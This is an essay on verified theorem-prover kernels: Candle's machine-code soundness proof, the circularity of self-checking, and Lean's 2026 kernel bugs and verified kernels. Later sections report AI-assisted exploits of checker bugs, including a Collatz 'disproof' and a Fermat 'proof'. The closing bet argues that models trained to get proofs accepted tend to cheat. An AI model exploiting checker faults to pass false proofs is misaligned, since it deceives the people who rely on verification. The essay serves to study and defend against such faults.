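The resulting theorem concerns a special output channel that only the kernel can use. In words, it states:

> If Candle's machine code is loaded correctly and the processor starts at the beginning of that code, the run never goes wrong, and anything the program sends on the kernel's channel is the text of a theorem that follows by the rules of higher-order logic in some context.

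The channel is necessary because a user can make Candle print any text, including a line that looks like a proof of False, so the soundness theorem cannot guarantee that everything on the screen is true. The kernel therefore has its own printing function, which writes out a theorem and its context in a form that is hard to read but unambiguous. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, this function sends its text to the ordinary output by default. To separate it from other output, a user has to edit a C file and rebuild the program.

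Someone who relies on this output still has to read the context, which contains the definitions and any axioms the user has added. A theorem about prime numbers is of little use if the definition of "prime" is wrong. If a user adds False as an axiom, the kernel can correctly report that False follows in that context.

The final theorem is about what follows by the rules, so it needs no assumption about sets. That assumption is needed when one uses the 2016 soundness proof to conclude that the printed statement is true. One must also trust that HOL4 checked the proofs correctly, that the mathematical model of the processor matches the real one, that the operating system loads the program properly, and that the C code behind the channel passes on the text unchanged.

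Milawa, which Jared Davis wrote in the style of the prover ACL2, had a proof that reached machine code before Candle did. Myreen and Davis produced that proof, and Wiedijk's question whether they could do the same for HOL Light prompted the work on Candle. Milawa's logic, which has recursive functions but no quantifiers, is weaker than HOL, so its soundness could be proved in HOL4 without extra assumptions about sets. Milawa also runs on a Lisp system that is much simpler than an ML compiler. Candle brought verification down to machine code to a logic and a style of interaction that many people already use for large proofs.

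### Using Candle, and a larger kernel

Candle accepts the same OCaml syntax as HOL Light but does not yet run all HOL Light code. In 2022 it could run most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup and many from its libraries. According to the project's README, Candle supports "much (but not all)" of the basic theories. The missing parts include the help system, the database for searching theorems and the automatic prover metis. Most proofs written with HOL Light's usual commands work unchanged, but other code may need editing because CakeML lacks some features of OCaml. One of these is pointer equality, which was also a gap in the 2006 model. In Candle the pointer equality test always returns false, so code that uses it as a shortcut makes the full comparison instead.

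Verification also lets Candle's developers add code for direct calculation to the kernel, which other HOL provers leave out. To prove that the numbers in the list [5; 9; 1] add up to 15, HOL provers usually use rewriting, repeatedly searching for an equation that matches part of the expression and substituting one side for the other. Even adding two numbers takes many steps, since the logic represents them as strings of binary digits. A direct calculation would be much faster, but its code would have to go into the kernel, and people trust these kernels largely because they are small enough to read.

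Abrahamsson and Myreen added such a calculation to Candle. The new kernel function translates the expression into a simpler form, evaluates it with the computer's own arithmetic, and returns a theorem that the expression equals the result. They proved that the ordinary rules could have derived every such theorem, so the larger kernel accepts nothing new. The function handles only numbers, pairs built from them, and functions on these that the user defines by equations. It also has to check that operations such as addition have their usual definitions, because a user could have defined them differently. In their tests, it sped up some calculations by several orders of magnitude.

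In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, Abrahamsson, Myreen, Norrish and colleagues (2025) then copied the function into HOL4 with minor changes. There it sped up the evaluation of part of the CakeML compiler by an order of magnitude. But HOL4's implementation has no soundness proof, so its users have to trust that the copy is faithful.

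## Whether a checker's proof about itself is a reason to trust it

Harrison used HOL Light to check a proof about HOL Light's own kernel. Gödel's theorem limits what a checker can prove about itself even if the checker works perfectly. The circularity argument is a separate objection, and it concerns a checker that may not work perfectly:

1. Suppose the kernel has a fault that lets it accept some false theorems.
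2. The claim that the kernel is sound is then false, but it could be one of the false theorems the kernel accepts.
3. HOL Light might therefore accept a proof of its own soundness even though it is unsound.
4. So the fact that HOL Light accepted such a proof is no reason to trust it.

Harrison raised this possibility himself. The first three steps are right, but the fourth does not follow from them. How much the acceptance counts depends on how likely a faulty kernel is to accept the proof, compared with a sound one:

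odds of soundness afterwards = odds before × P(accepts if sound) / P(accepts if faulty)

Suppose someone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the kernel is sound, and a sound kernel would certainly accept the proof. If a faulty kernel would certainly accept it too, seeing the proof accepted leaves the odds at 9 to 1, as the circularity argument claims. If a faulty kernel would accept it only one time in ten, the odds rise to 90 to 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but the disagreement is about how likely a faulty kernel is to accept the proof.

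Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in the consistency proof. A good reason to agree is that a false theorem has no valid proof, so any accepted proof of one must contain a step that the kernel wrongly accepts. An honest author unaware of the bug would have to trigger it by accident, at a point where correct reasoning would have failed.

The capture bug in type instantiation can occur only when two variables have the same name but different types. Harrison's proof covers such variables, but it represents them as data, pairing names with types. The proof's own formulas need not contain any such variables, so a kernel with this bug could check the whole proof without the bug affecting the result.

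This reply covers only the parts of the kernel that the theorem describes. The 2006 model left out the definitional principles, so a fault in them would not make Harrison's theorem false, and proving the theorem does not test for one. The reply also assumes that nobody is looking for a fault to exploit.

### Checking the proof in another prover

Harrison's other reply was that HOL Light could write out its proofs for a different program to check. Steven Obua had made HOL Light's proof logs checkable in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal organization. Harrison concluded that "we effectively have a proof in Isabelle/HOL too", but he was describing what the tools allowed and did not report running the check. Myreen and colleagues later replayed his development in HOL4, so a second kernel has processed its steps.

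Kumar, Arthan and their co-authors faced a version of the same objection, because they used HOL4, which nobody has verified, to verify a prover of similar or lesser complexity. They replied that one can regard HOL4 "merely as a tool to help us organise our development", since others can export the proofs and check them independently. They accepted that one must trust something in the end, but it does not have to be HOL4.

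Exporting a proof to another checker removes the circularity, but that checker may have faults of its own. Even so, a false proof then has to get past both. If each checker had a one in a hundred chance of accepting a particular false proof, and these chances were independent, both would accept it one time in ten thousand. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 implement much the same logic as HOL Light, and a mistake in the logic itself could affect all three.

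Kumar and colleagues also replied that the work is useful whatever one thinks of the checker. Writing a formal account of a prover clarifies how it works and uncovers the kinds of bugs that provers have in practice. Their work had exposed errors in the ProofPower specification. This benefit is not circular, because someone who gets stuck on a proof step and then finds a bug in the code can confirm the bug by running the code. But it is better evidence about the bugs people found than about any that remain.

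They suggested going further by replaying the correctness proof in the verified prover itself. This would come closer to true self-verification than any prover had, but they acknowledged that it would not rule out unsoundness, because the prover might have a flaw that stops it from detecting an error in its own correctness proof. They would still have had high confidence in such a prover if there were also other evidence, such as a short and readable implementation.

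*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, studies whether a prover may rely on what a copy of itself has proved without checking the proof again. The prover would need a principle of the form "if φ has a proof, then φ". Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, implies that a logic can prove this about its own proofs only when it can already prove φ. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a large cardinal, which let them build a model of HOL inside HOL4 and show that φ has the same meaning inside the model and outside it. If φ has a proof, it is true in the model by soundness, so it is also true outside the model. The principle saves the prover from repeating work, but it does not answer the circularity argument, because a fault in HOL4 could also affect the proof of the principle.

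### The kernel bugs of 2026

Before 2026, bugs in provers had rarely led to false results by accident. Makarius Wenzel, a developer of Isabelle, told its users that no LCF-style prover had been completely correct at any time in recent decades. Yet Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, quoted Paulson as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro pointed out that people usually demonstrate a bug by proving a contradiction. They set out to break the system, and a contradiction is harder to mistake for a real result.

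Many users also relied on nobody exploiting the faults they knew about. HOL Light's kernel can be bypassed through OCaml, and a contributor to *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018), another mailing-list discussion, said the popular attitude was that users should take care not to do so.

AI models made it much easier to search for faults. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in several checkers. He found seven in the proof assistant Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent checker for the proof assistant Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Patrick Hulin later found a bug in that kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July.

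Three days later Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof. De Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check on certain data type definitions, and the old nanoda made that check but left out a different one. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, placed where the old nanoda would accept it.

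Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after he reported it. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it the week before. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug in the launch of his company, which uses Candle.

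De Moura, Lean's creator, concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. Lean (2026) had argued in slides from early June that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone. The Collatz case only partly supports this. Both kernels accepted the false proof, and a second kernel offers much less protection against someone who can search for a fault in each and combine them. The one-in-ten-thousand calculation assumed that a false proof reached the two checkers by chance.

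Separate programs can also share faults. Carneiro's lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported the code that handles these data types from the official one.

Harrison's first reply has a similar weakness. It is convincing for a proof he wrote himself to find out whether his code was correct, but less so for one from a system that tried many approaches until a checker accepted one. There is little evidence so far that AI systems exploit bugs in checkers without being asked. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) called the apparent exceptions "publicity stunts".

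### Which faults a soundness proof would exclude

A soundness proof of the running kernel would have ruled out the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". De Moura described it as an implementation bug rather than a hole in Lean's theory, and such a proof is meant to catch implementation bugs. Carneiro had begun one for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover the data types involved. De Moura expected that completing that part would have exposed the bug. A soundness proof of nanoda would likewise have ruled out the bug in that checker.

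To exploit the 22 July bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's developers noted that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Proving the kernel's functions correct would remove this bug but not those cruder methods. Candle's proof rules out both kinds of attack in Candle because it also covers the code that users run alongside the kernel. Lean's usual defence is to export the proof to a file that contains no executable code and check it in a separate process. This was enough to stop the 22 July bug, but the one Kumar used still worked after the export.

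Other faults lie outside the kernel. Using GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a function for cutting up strings whose compiled code gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* derives a contradiction from this mismatch and uses it to "prove" the theorem. The method needs an optional feature that accepts the output of compiled code as an axiom. The kernel then reasons correctly from a false axiom, so a soundness proof of the kernel would not prevent this. Users can detect the problem by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. Candle's function for direct calculation avoids this kind of fault because its developers proved that the ordinary rules could derive every result it returns.

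In another case, a tester looking for bugs in a program with Lean proofs found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct. A kernel verified only as a set of functions depends on its compiler and runtime in the same way. Candle's theorem describes its machine code, so a comparable error would have to be in something the theorem assumes is correct, such as the operating system.

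### Verified kernels for Lean

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding kernels with soundness proofs. Breitner first tried a different approach, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. Every accepted proof would come with its own justification, so nobody would need to verify the whole program. He abandoned this version after a few weeks because the extra work made it too slow.

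He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel written in Lean, and proved it consistent. "Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent, much as Harrison's proof for full HOL assumed axiom I. Verification did not make the kernel slower. On Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

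The circularity argument applies again to the con-leche consistency proof. An AI system wrote this proof that one Lean kernel is sound, and the official Lean kernel, in which people had found several bugs that summer, accepted it. Harrison's point about coincidence gives some reassurance, since the two kernels are different programs and a person supervised the work closely. But the proof would be more convincing if several other kernels had also checked it, for the same reason that Harrison wanted his proof to be checkable in Isabelle/HOL.

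Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime would have the same bug as Lean's, so he recommends checking important proofs with both checkers. His approach combines soundness proofs, which exclude mistakes in the kernels' own code, with independent implementations, which protect against mistakes in the compilers and runtimes.

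### How Lean users checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

This approach had its largest test on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. No one could read it all before deciding whether to believe it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published nine days earlier on what tests AI-generated Lean code needs.

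*The statement must be correct.* Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Under this definition, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is one of −2, −4, −6, … or s = 1. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, whereas a function in Lean has a value everywhere.

*The library must compile.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.

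*The library must prove that statement and not a similar one.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found an exact match.

The proof must be valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers accepted the exported file. The file contained no executable code, so a malicious program in the original library could not have interfered.

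*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded many of these checks as they ran. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. A sound checker can fail to accept a valid proof, because soundness guarantees only that it accepts no false ones.

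Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. This mattered because the library used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault in the string function, and a proof that exploited that fault would have added an axiom to the list. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled the library separately at the University of Waterloo and got the same results from the axiom list, Lean's kernel and nanoda.

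These checks are much stronger evidence than the acceptance of the Collatz "disproof" by two kernels. A false proof would have had to exploit a fault in every checker, including con-leche, whose code has a soundness proof. The checks do not show that Lean's logic itself can be trusted. That logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added is consistent, which is a much stronger assumption than Harrison's axiom I. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean and this set theory also prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. A doubt about what Lean can prove in second-order arithmetic is therefore a doubt about this set theory, and running more checkers would not settle it.

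### Proofs that people can read

Paulson has argued for a different safeguard, writing formal proofs that people can read. A reader who follows the argument does not have to rely entirely on the checker. Paulson accepts that checkers, including his own, will go on having bugs. Discussing the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote that for all he knew someone would discover "a new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle the next day.

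The Collatz case supports him. Two kernels accepted the "disproof", but according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Writing its faulty definition as ordinary Lean code even produced an error, because the part of Lean that processes such code made the check that the kernel had left out.

A proof with millions of lines is much harder to read. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide for human readers to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A shortened Lean version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. For at least the first few days, mathematicians had to accept the result by trusting the checkers rather than by following the argument.

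*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, about whether human inspection can keep up. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Lean's recommended checks and then survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. He reasons that training rewards models for getting proofs accepted, and that models trained this way tend to cheat. Thomas bets against it because Lean gives experts many ways to examine a suspicious proof, and an exploit that gets past one of them will probably fail another. He still expects more bugs and cheating, and he worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof.
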